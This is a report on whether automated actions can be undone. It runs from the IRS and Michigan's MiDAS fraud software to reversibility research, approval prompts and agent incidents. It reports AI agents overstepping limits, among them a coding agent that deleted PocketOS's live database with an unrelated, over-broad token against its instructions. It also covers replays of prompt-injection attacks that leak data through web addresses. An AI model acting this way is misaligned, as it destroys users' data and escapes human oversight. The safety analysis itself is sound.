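| Received the refund | 4.4% | 2.2% |

Nearly three years after the refunds were due, the letters more than doubled the response. The IRS paid the people in the sample $3.8 million, including about $548,000 in interest, though the comparison group suggests that around half of them would have received their refunds anyway.

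The 7.2 percent is the response rate among people who had already failed to answer for years, not among flagged taxpayers in general, as Bloomberg Law described it. It does not show how many silent taxpayers are honest, because about 1,100 people in the sample had changed address or had their letter returned, and callers heard a message warning that a reply could take four weeks.

The 88,000 people had a median income below $7,500 and a median refund of about $1,800. Within the sample, those who proved their identity had a median income of $16,300, compared with $6,700 for the rest. The identity check may therefore be screening out both thieves and people who struggle with official procedures. In a related study, many taxpayers said they never received the IRS letter. The Taxpayer Advocate Service urged the IRS to send follow-up letters, but the IRS declined.

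### Michigan's automatic fraud findings

Michigan went much further than holding money. In October 2013 its Unemployment Insurance Agency launched the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS), rule-based software that a federal judge called "by no means a marvel of artificial intelligence". The agency wrote the rules as "logic trees", in which each answer leads to a fixed next step. The judge's opinion in *Cahoo v. FAST Enterprises LLC* (U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan) describes how a case could proceed without any employee making a decision.

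1. The software found a discrepancy between the wages an employer had reported and the benefits a person had claimed.
2. It sent the person a questionnaire, with 10 days to reply online or 14 days by post.
3. If no reply came, it recorded a finding of deliberate fraud. Some multiple-choice answers had the same result, even if the person said the mistake was unintentional.
4. It demanded the benefits back, plus a penalty of two to four times the amount.
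5. If the person didn't appeal within 30 days or pay, it had the state and federal governments divert their tax refunds. If that didn't cover the debt, the agency took part of their wages.

MiDAS could not assess whether anyone had meant to deceive the agency. The new questionnaire also didn't warn people that failing to reply would count as fraud. According to an earlier opinion from the same U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, the questionnaire didn't tell people why the agency suspected them either.

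Some of the discrepancies came from the agency's own arithmetic. Suppose a woman earns $5,200 in the first four weeks of a 13-week quarter, loses her job and claims benefits for the other nine weeks. If her employer reports only the quarterly total, the agency could spread it evenly over the quarter. She would then seem to have hidden $400 of pay for each week she claimed benefits.

Patti Jo Cahoo's case shows how large the debts could become. Her benefits ended in June 2013. The following May, an employee opened a fraud case and the system posted a questionnaire to her online account. She says she didn't see the questionnaire. A year later, the agency demanded that she repay $7,095 in benefits and pay a $28,380 penalty. Cahoo admitted deleting some of the agency's emails, which may have been careless but was not evidence that she had lied about why she left her job.

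Michelle Davison had moved, and the post office returned a notice from the agency in November 2014. She gave the agency her new address in December, but it never sent the questionnaire again. She says she first learned of the fraud finding when the IRS diverted her 2015 tax refund. She won her appeal in May 2017.

Employees worked on some of these cases, but they had to apply the same logic trees. A consulting firm had advised the agency to have an examiner review each decision that the software recommended. Examiners would have needed a manager's approval only when they disagreed with the software, which would have made its mistakes easier to accept than to correct. The agency instead automated many decisions completely.

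### What the 93 percent figure means

Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reported the best-known figure about MiDAS, that 93 percent of its fraud findings were wrong, after the state had checked part of its caseload. Michigan Building Trades (2017) reports that the state had reviewed 22,427 of 53,633 findings and decided that 20,965 of those reviewed were not fraud.

The figure is real, but the state's completed review reports a lower one. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) covers 62,784 fraud findings that people had not appealed.

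| Who made the original finding | Findings reviewed | Share reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Software alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| Software, then an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |
| All | 62,784 | About 70% |

People could still owe money after a fraud finding was reversed. The agency says that in most of the reversed cases, people had received benefits they weren't entitled to but had not intended to commit fraud. In others, the agency had drawn the wrong conclusion from the employer's quarterly wage figures. The 85 percent is therefore the error rate for fraud accusations, and the error rate for finding overpayments was presumably lower. The agency had an interest in stressing the overpayments, but MiDAS should have distinguished them from fraud too.

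Averaged wages accounted for 72 percent of the reversals in one large batch of cases that employees had worked on, according to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017). The US Department of Labor later barred wage averaging. The agency reversed these cases unless an employer supplied weekly figures, so some people who had hidden wages may have benefited.

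The lower reversal rate for cases with an investigator suggests that human review helped, but those cases may have differed from the others from the start. Nearly half of the findings in cases with an investigator were still reversed.

### Getting the money back

The agency stopped issuing automatic fraud findings in August 2015. It later agreed to suspend collection on those findings and review the cases to settle a federal lawsuit. The state also made it illegal to find fraud based solely on a discrepancy identified by a computer. The Associated Press (2017) reported that by August 2017 Michigan was refunding $20.8 million and had dropped criminal charges against 186 people.

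Returning the money also took effort. In State of Michigan's *State seeks help to reach those due unemployment insurance fraud refunds* (2019), officials asked the public to help them reach about 500 people who had not claimed their refunds. According to a speaker in WDET's *Hundreds Still Awaiting Vindication After Being Accused of Unemployment Fraud* (2017), some people who had missed the original notices did not learn of the accusation for more than a year, and the agency was still contesting their requests to reopen their cases.

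A refund also didn't cover everything that had happened in the meantime. Three of the five people who sued in *Cahoo* filed for bankruptcy in 2016 and listed the agency's demands among their debts. The agency opposed two of those bankruptcies. The three may have had other financial problems, and two of them admitted fraud in agreements with the agency in 2017, though one maintained that she had misreported her wages by mistake. The bankruptcy of the third, Cahoo, ended in January 2017, about three weeks before the agency issued a new decision in her case, so even a favourable one would have come too late to prevent the bankruptcy.

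Compensation took longer still, through a class action that began in 2015 and reached the Michigan Supreme Court twice. In 2019 the court let the case proceed but limited which claimants could take part, according to the State of Michigan (2022). In 2022 it ruled that they could receive money from the state for what it had done, as Michigan Public (2022) reported. The state agreed to pay $20 million, and a judge gave final approval in January 2024. Bridge Michigan reports that just over 3,000 people are sharing the money, although MIRS's *Judge Gives Final OK To UIA Fraud Lawsuit Settlement* (2024) says the agency initially estimated that more than 40,000 were affected.

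In FindLaw's *Cahoo v. SAS Institute Inc*, however, a federal appeals court ruled that two of the agency's supervisors were immune from the *Cahoo* plaintiffs' remaining claims. It noted that the state had taken these plaintiffs' money months or years after the fraud findings, and only after sending notices and offering several levels of appeal. The judges found that no earlier ruling had clearly established that the forms were unconstitutional, but they did not decide whether they were. Although people could appeal a finding several times before losing any money, they had only 30 days to file the first appeal, and some say they didn't know the finding existed.

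### The same silence, different consequences

Both agencies treated a missing reply as a sign of guilt. The difference lay in what they did next.

| | IRS identity hold | Michigan fraud finding |
|---|---|---|
| What an honest person lost | Use of the refund, possibly for good if they never replied | Repaid benefits, penalties, wages and tax refunds |
| Time to correct a mistake | An average of 13 days after the identity check, but 18 months for people who replied after the IRS archived their return | Until 2017 for many refunds, and 2024 for the class action |
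| Who had to act | Usually the taxpayer, though the IRS released some refunds itself | First the claimant, later the state after lawsuits and political pressure |

The harm per mistake was clearly greater in Michigan than at the IRS. The harm from a wrongly held refund is limited to the loss of the refund and the consequences of not having it. In Michigan, Cahoo faced a penalty four times the size of the disputed benefits.

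The total harm is harder to compare, because the IRS makes many more mistakes and even small harms can add up. If a wrong hold costs an honest taxpayer just $20 in time and trouble, the harm for the 2.4 million legitimate returns selected in 2024 comes to $48 million. That is more than the $40.8 million that Michigan refunded and paid in the settlement, although those payments don't cover all the harm Michigan did.

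The comparison also cannot isolate the effect of reversibility, because Michigan combined severe consequences with poor notices, unreliable wage data and no test of intent. If it had only held benefits on the same evidence, the harm might still have been serious, because unemployed people have little else to live on. The error rates also measure different things, since a legitimate tax return is one that the IRS has accepted as genuine, while a reversed fraud finding might still involve an overpayment. Nobody has surveyed people in both programmes to find out how many missed rent or went into debt.

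The two agencies also had different reasons to act before hearing from anyone. If the IRS released every refund after a fixed period without a reply, thieves could collect refunds by waiting, so the automatic deadline that could protect honest Medicare providers would work badly here. But the IRS can write again. The Taxpayer Advocate Service recommended a second letter after 30 to 60 days, and another when the same person's next return passes the filters, since the IRS may have a newer address by then.

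Michigan had much less reason to hurry, because it had already paid the benefits, knew who had received them, and could later deduct any proven debt from their wages or tax refunds. It would have lost little by leaving each case open until an employee had spoken to the person.

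## Sorting an AI agent's actions by whether they can be undone

The IRS and Michigan's unemployment agency each had only a few actions to choose from, so officials could have worked out in advance which ones they could undo. An AI agent may have hundreds of tools, and the same tool can be harmless in one call and destructive in the next. Before an agent can follow the rule, someone has to sort its actions or build software to sort them.

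### Training agents to find their way back

Researchers first studied the problem in reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions earn rewards. A robot that learns this way may knock a part off the table and then learn nothing more until a person picks it up. In *Leave no Trace*, Eysenbach, Gu and colleagues (2017) trained two policies (rules for choosing actions) together, one to do the task and one to return everything to its starting position. Before each action, the system estimated how likely the second policy was to restore the starting position afterwards. If the estimate was too low, the system cancelled the action and the second policy took over.

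In a small grid world, raising the required estimate from 0 to 0.4 cut the number of manual resets by 78 percent without slowing the agent down. In a simulated puck-pushing task, the method eventually matched ordinary training with half the manual resets. But the agent had to learn the estimates too, so it could still get stuck before it learned where the traps were.

Whether the starting state can be restored is a crude test of harm. A robot that has broken one vase can't restore that state, so a rule based only on this test gives it no reason to avoid breaking 99 more. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, also showed that such a rule can make an agent meddle. In their example, an agent crosses a restaurant where a conveyor belt is carrying sushi to a customer. The customer can't uneat the sushi, so an agent trying to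 preserve the starting state takes the dish off the belt.

Their alternative compares the world after an action with the world if the agent had done nothing, and counts the options that the action removed. The agent maximises

task reward − β × average loss of reachability,

where reachability measures how easily the agent can get to a given state, and β sets the weight of the penalty. If an action makes one of ten reachable states unreachable, the average loss is 0.1, and if it makes six unreachable, the loss is 0.6. The agent can still break eggs to make an omelette, because the reward outweighs the penalty, but it will walk around a vase.

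Krakovna and colleagues tested this in small grid worlds. A later method, attainable utility preservation, penalises changes in the agent's ability to achieve a range of other goals. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) builds on that method and adjusts the penalty's weight during use to control how often the agent breaks a constraint.

Sorstkins, Tariq and Bilal (2025), in *Learning to Undo*, combined a penalty for hard-to-reverse actions with a rollback that returned the agent to its previous position when an action turned out much worse than expected. They tested this in two toy worlds. In a 4-by-12 grid with a cliff along one edge, falls dropped from 2.2 to 0.004 per episode. In a 5-by-5 grid where a taxi carries passengers, illegal pick-ups and drop-offs dropped from 110 to 0.07 per episode. Rollback alone accounted for all the improvement, and the penalty alone did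 slightly worse than ordinary learning.

The taxi agent rolled back about 111 times per episode, almost exactly as often as the ordinary agent made illegal moves. It probably kept attempting illegal moves while the simulator kept cancelling them. A simulator can do this because a grid position is a number that the program can reset. The study shows how useful it is to undo actions where that is possible, but an agent that sends emails or handles glassware often can't.

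*REVERSAL-BENCH* (Shaik and Venkataraman, 2026) retested these and other methods in simulated worlds while gradually making mistakes harder to reverse, for example by moving a robot's target closer to the edge of a table. Without outside resets, agents got permanently stuck more often as the traps became harder to escape. In the worst version of a navigation task, Leave no Trace got stuck in nearly every run, but it never got stuck when the same layout had an escapable trap. One method that planned ahead eventually learned to cross the trap at speed.

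Small risks add up when nobody resets an agent, as when an AI agent works unattended for weeks. If each step carries a 0.1 percent chance of an irreversible mistake, the agent has a 37 percent chance of getting through 1,000 steps without one and less than a 1 percent chance of getting through 5,000.

### Five classes of action

People can also write down in advance which actions a language-model agent can undo. Waghmare and Sufi define five classes for this purpose, and the table applies them to some everyday actions.

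| Class | Everyday example | Suggested policy |
|---|---|---|
| R0: no effect | Read a calendar | Act alone |
| R1: restorable | Edit a private file after saving a copy | Act, then tell the user |
| R2: compensable at a known, limited cost | Book a train ticket with a $10 cancellation fee | Ask, or use a pre-approved budget |
| R3: hard to recover | Remove a colleague's access to a folder | Ask every time |
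| R4: irreversible | Email a price list to a customer | Never act without a person's authorization |

The file edit meets all three conditions for exact restoration. The saved copy records the old state, the agent has permission to write it back, and nobody outside has seen the change. The email fails the third condition because the customer may already have read it. Restoring a colleague's access may take one click, but the colleague could have missed a deadline in the meantime. The scheme puts all access changes in R3.

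The train ticket is more debatable because the railway now knows the traveller's name and plans, which a strict reviewer could call a disclosure. The scheme assigns R4 when an action's purpose is to send content to outsiders. If the action notifies someone only incidentally, its class depends on how recoverable the main change is. Reasonable people could draw the line between these two cases differently.

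As a precaution against missing information, the scheme puts unrecognised calls in R4. A call with several effects takes the class of the worst one. A rule can lower the class for particular inputs only if it identifies a specific safe form. For example, starting with "SELECT" isn't enough to make a database command safe, because such commands normally just read data but can also call a function that changes something.

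Saving the earlier state can also lower an action's class. A file edit qualifies for R1 once the operator's system confirms that it has saved the old version. If saving fails, the edit keeps its original class. A saved copy can't lower the class of a payment or a message to an outsider. The operator has to make the copy and check that it is complete, because the classifier does neither.

### Do people agree on the labels?

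Waghmare and Sufi drafted labels, with AI assistance, for 536 tools on 20 servers that use the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting AI models to software. They put 333 in R0 and 115 in R4, but only 31 in R1. If these labels are right, agents allowed to act alone whenever they can restore the earlier state could use only about 15 percent of the tools that change anything without approval. Routinely saving earlier versions could raise that share, at least for private files.

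The protocol already lets a tool's maker mark it as read-only or destructive, but the specification treats these marks as advisory, according to *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026). Waghmare and Sufi converted the marks on 481 tools into their own classes, and 118 of the results differed from the researchers' own labels. An agent relying on the marks would have used 20 tools without asking when the labels required approval, and would have asked before using 41 that didn't require it. Ten tools that the researchers labeled irreversible were marked read-only.

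These differences don't show which side was right. To check the labels, Sufi reviewed 150 tools and rated 148 of them. The ratings matched 75 of the draft labels, and 67 of the others were stricter. The check was not independent, since Sufi co-wrote the paper and approved 139 of the ratings in batches after an AI had proposed them. At least one proposal was wrong, because the AI called a browser-search tool harmless after missing its option to write results to a file.

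The match rate was lower for R1, the class that lets an agent change things without asking, than it was overall. Of the 31 tools with a draft label of R1, Sufi agreed on one and rated the other 30 more strictly. Waghmare and Sufi say that the disagreements partly reflect different assumptions about who might see a change and who could reverse it. An operator would therefore have to determine who could see and reverse changes in its own systems before relying on an R1 label.

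### Attacks, harmless tasks and web visits

The researchers also replayed 2,158 recorded runs of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an older model, to see where their software would have stopped to ask for approval. In 949 of the runs, the material the agent read contained instructions hidden by an attacker. The attack succeeded in 47 of those runs, and the researchers could link 29 of the 47 to a particular action.

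| When the software asks for approval | Attack actions caught, out of 29 | Requests in 1,209 harmless runs |
|---|---|---|
| Before high-severity actions only | 9 | 1,087 |
| Before any action that writes something | 18 | 1,895 |
| According to the reversibility classes | 29 | 1,904 |
| The same, with web visits as ordinary reads | 18 | 1,891 |

The classes caught the 11 extra attacks only because of how the software treats web visits. Opening a web page can send information out through the address, even though it looks like reading. An attacker could tell an agent to open a page whose address contains the text of a private message, and the attacker's server would record the message. So once the agent has read any data in a session, the software assigns class R4 to every call that could send data out, unless the destination is on an approved list. That list was empty in the replay.

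When the researchers treated web visits as ordinary reads, the classes caught 18 attack actions, the same as the simple rule. The improvement therefore came from one idea about web addresses, which an operator could probably add to the simple rule without sorting hundreds of tools into five classes.

The classes didn't reduce interruptions either. Both approaches produced about 1.6 approval requests per harmless run, and saving earlier file versions removed only one of the 1,904 requests. Few of the harmless tasks involved adding to files, so saved versions might help a coding agent more. An approval request stops an attack only if the person reading it refuses, and people are less likely to refuse when they see many requests.

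### When undoing erases a colleague's work

To test actual recovery, Waghmare and Sufi had an agent make an edit and then a colleague make another. They then tried three ways of removing the agent's edit.

| What the colleague did | Restore the whole old file | Restore only if the file is unchanged since | Merge the versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Works | Works | Works |
| Edited a different paragraph | Erases the colleague's edit | Leaves the file alone | Removes only the agent's edit |
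| Edited the same line | Erases the colleague's edit | Leaves the file alone | Leaves the file alone |

For all four versions of the test file, restoring the old file brought back the earlier state exactly but also destroyed legitimate work.

In Git, the system most programmers use to record versions of their code, the agent saved a version and a colleague then saved another. The usual command for going back one version removed the colleague's version from the branch and left the agent's in place, although the colleague's file was still on disk. When a merge of two lines of work was pending, the same command restored the files but lost the record that a merge was under way.

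In a database test, the agent created a table, a colleague added a row, and the agent deleted the table to undo its own action. The database then looked the same as it had at the start, so a before-and-after comparison would have counted the undo as a success even though the colleague's row was lost. A safer procedure first checked whether anyone else had changed the table and, if so, left it for a person to handle. When the agent had changed an existing row, the researchers could undo just that change and keep later changes to other rows.

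An R1 label can therefore expire. The agent may be able to restore a file perfectly at 10:00 but not at 10:05, if someone else has started building on the new version by then.

Whether an action can be undone can also depend on the software. Reopening a closed browser tab brought back unsaved text from a plain text box in the tested versions of Chromium and Firefox, but not in Safari. None of the three recovered unsaved text from a rich-text editor, so no single label for "close tab" fits all these cases. These were small tests with artificial files and one change at a time, so they show ways that undo can fail but not how often it does.

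### Looking for a way back before acting

*POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) replaces fixed labels with a search for ways to undo an action. For each tool that changes something, a person first records which other tools can reverse the change and how completely. Before the agent makes a call, the software looks for a sequence of calls that would undo it.

Each undo step gets a score from 0 to 1, and the whole sequence gets the score of its lowest-scoring step. If cancelling a booking loses a tenth of its value, that step might score 0.9. A step with an effect on the outside world that nobody can reverse scores 0, and so does its sequence. The software refuses any call whose sequence scores below 0.80, and a person can inspect the sequence to see why.

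Kang and colleagues tested the method on simulated customer service for an airline, a shop and a telecom company, using six AI models. Average task scores rose in 8 of the 18 combinations of model and business. On the airline tasks, the four weaker models gained between 0.11 and 0.18 points on a scale from 0 to 1, but the strongest model's score fell from 0.66 to 0.54. On the retail tasks, gpt-oss-120B's score fell from 0.46 to 0.21. The software there mostly blocked returns, exchanges and cancellations, which customers may well have wanted.

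The airline gains may have little to do with reversibility. For one model, Kang and colleagues tried a version with no usable undo steps, so it blocked nearly every change. That version gained 0.087 points, while the full method gained 0.080 in the same set of tests. A weak agent may do better just because something stops it from acting, and the researchers acknowledge that they haven't shown a benefit over blanket refusal. They also never tested the undo sequences by running them.

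A customer who asks to return a jacket has already decided to return it, so if the return is hard to reverse, that is a reason to confirm the request, not to refuse it. POLAR has a setting that asks for confirmation, but its surviving records are too inconsistent to show how well that setting performs. The main results therefore test a harsher rule than the earlier sections' rule of letting people decide on irreversible actions.

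### Acting first and compensating later

Other systems let the agent act, then try to repair the damage if something goes wrong. Many borrow from "sagas", a database technique from 1987. As *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) explains, a saga splits a long job into small steps and pairs each one with an action that offsets it.

Kang and colleagues describe two systems of this kind. SagaLLM prepares the offsetting actions when it plans a job and runs them in reverse order if a step fails. If an agent booked a flight and then a hotel for a conference, only to find the conference full, it would cancel the hotel and then the flight. STRATUS repairs cloud computing systems in limited steps and records the state before each one. A separate "undo agent" can reverse the recorded actions, depending on a measure of how serious the problem is.

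Kang and colleagues also tried a simplified method based on SagaLLM in the customer-service tests. The simplified method raised average scores in 7 of the 18 combinations, but this result doesn't test SagaLLM itself, and a task score doesn't show whether the compensation worked. Suitable tests can be hard to find. *RAC* rejected one benchmark because it contained only read-only operations, which leave nothing to undo.

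Compensation can fail even when every cancellation goes through. If a colleague has bought a non-refundable train ticket to meet the traveller, cancelling the flight doesn't refund the colleague. *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* (2026) calls this "phantom compensation", because the agent has offset its own action but an outside consequence remains. The paper also describes a case where the connection drops just after an agent requests a payment. The software may be unable to determine whether the payment went through, and a refund could then give away money that was never spent.

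*Tracking State Footprints* (2026) argues that outside services need redesigning for agents. Under its proposal, a service would attach an identifier to everything that follows from a task, so that it could revert all the effects together, and would give each agent a private copy to experiment on. Most services today were built for people, who make fewer and more deliberate requests than agents do. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, says rollback is the rarest capability it examined, and reversing outside effects such as payments is rarer still.

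Undo is also useful when the agent has made no mistake but the user changes their mind. *Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) sorts actions into four classes: those that change nothing (which it calls idempotent), reversible, compensable and irreversible. When a new instruction arrives, the paper's method finds the earliest compensable or irreversible action that conflicts with it, returns to the point just before that action and keeps all the earlier work. In one run, the user changed an indoor dinner to an outdoor barbecue. The agent kept eight steps, compensated for one and replanned the rest.

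The experiment compared this method with several alternatives across 1,008 runs with the model DeepSeek-V3. The method's results were about as good as those from starting over (3.07 against 3.17 out of 5), and it discarded an average of 0.8 completed actions per run, compared with 11.4 for starting over. But every tool was simulated and already labeled with its class, so the experiment tested only how to use good labels and didn't address how to get them.

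Zhai and colleagues list a sent email as compensable because the sender can follow it with a correction. Waghmare and Sufi would put the same email in R4 if it went to an outsider. Under the policy in the table above, an agent could send a compensable email within a pre-approved budget, but would need a person's authorization to send an R4 email. A correction can fix a wrong meeting time, but it can't undo the leak of a medical record. A good label for "send email" would therefore depend on what the email contains and who receives it.

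### A security agent that takes only reversible measures

*SENTINEL-RL*, the security system from the first section, comes closest to the rule stated there. A second AI model must check the evidence before the agent independently takes a reversible measure, such as quarantining an inbox. Measures that need a person's approval include disconnecting a computer and shutting down part of the network.

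The paper calls these last measures irreversible, although reconnecting a computer is usually easy. The label seems to reflect how much damage an outage could do before anyone ended it. Asking a person first is sensible in such cases because the damage could be severe, but a system that records the reason as irreversibility will be harder to check and adjust.

In tests on eight days of real network records that included staged attacks, 91 percent of the system's attack verdicts were correct, and it found 87 percent of the attacks. It took a median of 6.3 seconds to go from the first warning to a written recommendation. But the trained part of the system can only choose an investigative step, such as checking firewall records, or give a final verdict. The reported results don't cover quarantining inboxes or running the agent's reversal scripts.

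*SENTINEL-RL* also contradicts itself about how much the agent may do. In one passage the agent may take reversible measures automatically, and in another a person must approve every change to the infrastructure. The paper is therefore better evidence that engineers find the rule attractive than that the rule works. If the agent acted alone on every attack verdict, about 9 in 100 of its interventions would hit legitimate users. A security team could measure the harm in a drill by cutting off volunteers' sessions, running the reversal scripts, and recording how long each person was locked out and what work they lost.

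## AI agents in use: approval prompts, deleted data and outside effects

Companies that sell AI agents already include settings that determine when an agent acts alone and when it stops to ask for approval, though researchers have not yet agreed on which actions can be undone.

### When products ask for approval

The simplest setting lets an agent read freely but makes it ask before changing anything. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, used to work this way by default, according to the company's *Our framework for developing safe and trustworthy agents*. Mistral AI's *Safety and approvals* describes a similar rule for the company's Work agent, which stops before it creates, modifies, sends, posts or deletes anything in an outside system. The rule is easy to understand, but it requires the same approval for adding a line to a draft as for deleting a customer database.

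*Magentic-UI* sorts actions more finely, into those that are always, maybe or never irreversible, and has a second language model judge the "maybe" group. The user also has to accept a plan before the agent starts, and can give the agent a list of permitted websites. The agent then needs approval to visit any other site.

Newer coding agents leave most approval decisions to a second model. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a classifier that checks the agent's tool calls and blocks those that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's own environment. The agent then looks for another way to do the task or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval. The maker of Cursor, another coding tool, reports that its classifier blocks about 4 percent of the actions it reviews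 and that users are interrupted at least once in about 7 percent of chats that use it.

Personal agents are harder to govern because much of their work involves other people. In September 2026 OpenAI launched Dots, agents that run continuously and can schedule meetings and arrange travel, according to CBS News' *Sam Altman unveils "dots," OpenAI's new AI personal agent*. *Dots opens up* (Ortiz, 2026) reports that they can now sign in to websites, and that a ChatGPT feature called Wallet completes purchases with the user's approval. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* gives the example of a TV that drops in price a few weeks after the user bought it. The agent notices the drop, checks the shop's price-match policy, and starts a refund request once the user approves. This is close to what the rule would require, because the agent does only the harmless research alone and a person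 authorizes the message to the shop.

ChatGPT's settings for connected apps range from asking before every read to allowing all supported actions. A middle option automatically approves only "low-risk" actions. According to OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT*, an action may need more review if it is difficult to undo, but also if it can affect another service or expose sensitive information.

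### How often people refuse

Irreversible actions appear to be rare. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined nearly a million tool calls by customers' agents using Anthropic's models and classified 0.8 percent as irreversible actions, such as emailing a customer. Waghmare and Sufi classified 21 percent of their 536 tools as irreversible, but agents probably use those tools much less often than tools for reading and editing. The two studies also used different criteria.

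Anthropic's figure is rough. Its Claude model graded each call separately, so the grades don't reflect the combined effect of a series of calls. Nearly half of the calls were for software engineering, where people can undo a lot.

If the figure is about right, it supports the rule. An agent that makes 500 tool calls a day would take about four irreversible actions, and a person could carefully consider four requests a day but not 500.

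When products ask for approval of many reversible actions as well as the irreversible ones, people mostly say yes. Claude Code users approve 97 percent of permission prompts, which doesn't prove they are careless, since most of the commands are probably harmless. The same users reject 39 percent of the plans the agent presents. This suggests that they pay more attention to a plan than to a single command, although they may reject many plans over taste rather than safety.

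Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 paid testers is better evidence. The testers worked on coding tasks in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not for what. Partway through, Anthropic replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers rejected it 13.6 percent of the time, while the classifier blocked 89 percent of the same commands.

| | Classifier blocked the command | Classifier allowed it |
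|---|---|---|
| Tester rejected it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

The classifier let through 116 dangerous commands, and the testers caught only six of those, so having them check the classifier's work would have added almost no protection. The testers rejected about 17 percent of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts.

The testers had nothing of their own to lose, so they may have checked commands less carefully than an engineer would when an employer's database could be deleted. Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety system had flagged for review. Among these, serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3 percent of manually approved sessions and 2.4 percent of auto mode sessions. This comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment because users choose their own mode and may choose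 differently for risky work.

As people gain experience with an agent, they tend to shift from approving its actions to supervising it as it works. New users let Claude Code run without any manual approval in roughly 20 percent of sessions, while users with 750 sessions do so in more than 40 percent. Experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in about 9 percent of its turns compared with 5 percent for new users. But interrupting protects the user only if the harmful action is slow or reversible.

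### The PocketOS deletion

On April 24, 2026, an AI agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company whose software runs car rental businesses. The founder, Jer Crane, described the incident while the data was still missing, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*. Mahmoud Abdelwahab later gave the version of Railway, the cloud company that hosted the database, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*.

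1. The agent, Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in PocketOS's staging environment, a copy of the system for testing. It ran into a mismatch in login credentials.
2. Nobody had asked it to delete anything, but it tried to fix the mismatch by deleting a storage volume on Railway.
3. To do that it needed a token, a digital key to the company's account. It found one in an unrelated file. Crane had created the token to manage web domains, but it gave access to everything in the account.
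4. The agent sent a single delete command to Railway's API, the interface through which other software gives Railway instructions. The volume held the live database, and Railway deleted it without asking for confirmation. By Crane's account, this took nine seconds.

The agent's instructions prohibited it from running destructive or irreversible commands unless the user asked for them. But an instruction in a prompt cannot stop a command, and no other safeguard stopped this one. Crane says Railway offered no way to limit what a token could do. Abdelwahab says tokens with narrower permissions existed, but admits that the setup process made the broadest one the easiest to create.

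The most important missing safeguard was a delay before permanent deletion, which Railway already provided on its website. When a person deleted a volume there, the company kept it for 48 hours in case they changed their mind, but the same request sent by software through the API deleted the volume immediately. Anyone who had classified "delete volume" by trying it on the website would have called it reversible.

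PocketOS's recent backups seemed to have been deleted with the volume, so Crane restored a three-month-old copy. The next day, a Saturday, rental businesses had no record of customers who arrived to collect cars. Crane spent the day helping to rebuild bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still couldn't tell him whether it could recover the data.

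Railway then restored the data, apparently in full, according to Tom's Hardware. Abdelwahab explains that Railway keeps separate backups in another location for disasters, and that the delete command had made the customer's own backups look unavailable. He doesn't say which copy the company used. On May 1, Railway (2026) announced that deletions through the API could now also be undone for 48 hours.

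The deletion was not reversible by the definition in the first section, even though the data came back. The rental businesses had already lost a day's work, and PocketOS had no assurance in advance that any of the data could be recovered.

### Christiano's case for low stakes

The strongest general argument for the rule comes from AI safety researcher Paul Christiano's blog post *Low-stakes alignment* (2021). Christiano calls a situation low-stakes if people care very little about any small number of an AI system's decisions, and care only about its average behaviour over a period much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain it.

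Under that condition, developers don't have to foresee every rare situation in which the system might fail. They can evaluate the decisions that come up and train the system on the results. It will still make mistakes, but people can correct it before the mistakes together cause much harm.

Suppose a bad decision by an agent costs at most $5, and its owner notices and fixes each new kind of mistake within 100 decisions. Each kind of mistake then costs at most $500, whatever its cause. If a single decision can cost $1 million, that limit no longer holds, and the owner has to get that decision right the first time. Restricting an agent to actions that people can cheaply undo is one way to keep the cost of each decision low enough that its owner can fix mistakes after they happen.

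Christiano assumes low stakes to isolate one part of the alignment problem, finding a good objective to train a system on. He doesn't claim that AI systems' decisions really are low-stakes, and those that aren't need other methods. The assumption requires that AI systems can't quickly take control of resources or corrupt the process that retrains them.

Even when the assumption holds, reversible actions only give people time to correct a system. Someone still has to be able to tell good decisions from bad ones, and to use that time. Michigan's unemployment agency let its software issue fraud findings for nearly two years before ending the practice. An agent whose owner measures the wrong thing could make small, individually harmless mistakes for just as long.

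### Where agents differ from claims review

Holding a claim is one action with a fairly clear effect, but an agent takes many actions, and **a series of them can destroy something even if each looks easy to undo**. Vanlightly's *Remediation* describes a user who asked Google's Gemini CLI agent to move some files into a new folder. The command to create the folder failed, but the agent continued as if it had worked. Although moving a file is normally among the safest things an agent can do, each move then destroyed a file.

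Earlier steps can also change what a later command does. *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More*, by the engineer Alexey Grigorev (writing as alexeyondata), describes how in February 2026 he lost a course platform with two and a half years of students' work. He was using Claude Code with Terraform, a tool that builds and removes cloud systems according to a file listing what exists. That file was on his old computer, so Terraform started building duplicates of everything. Grigorev stopped it and told the agent to delete the duplicates. Meanwhile, he copied over the file from his old computer, and the agent replaced the current file with it. The agent then ran Terraform's "destroy" command, which now applied to the real platform.

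An approval prompt would probably not have prevented the deletion. The agent had announced the command, and Grigorev let it run because removing the duplicates with the tool that made them seemed logical. He recovered the data because Amazon, the cloud provider, found a copy on its side and restored it 24 hours later. Grigorev now keeps backups that Terraform does not control, tests every night that one of them can be restored, and runs destructive commands himself. For purchases, the equivalent safeguard is a limit on total spending. With a cap of $20 per purchase and no overall budget, an agent can still spend $950 in 50 purchases of $19.

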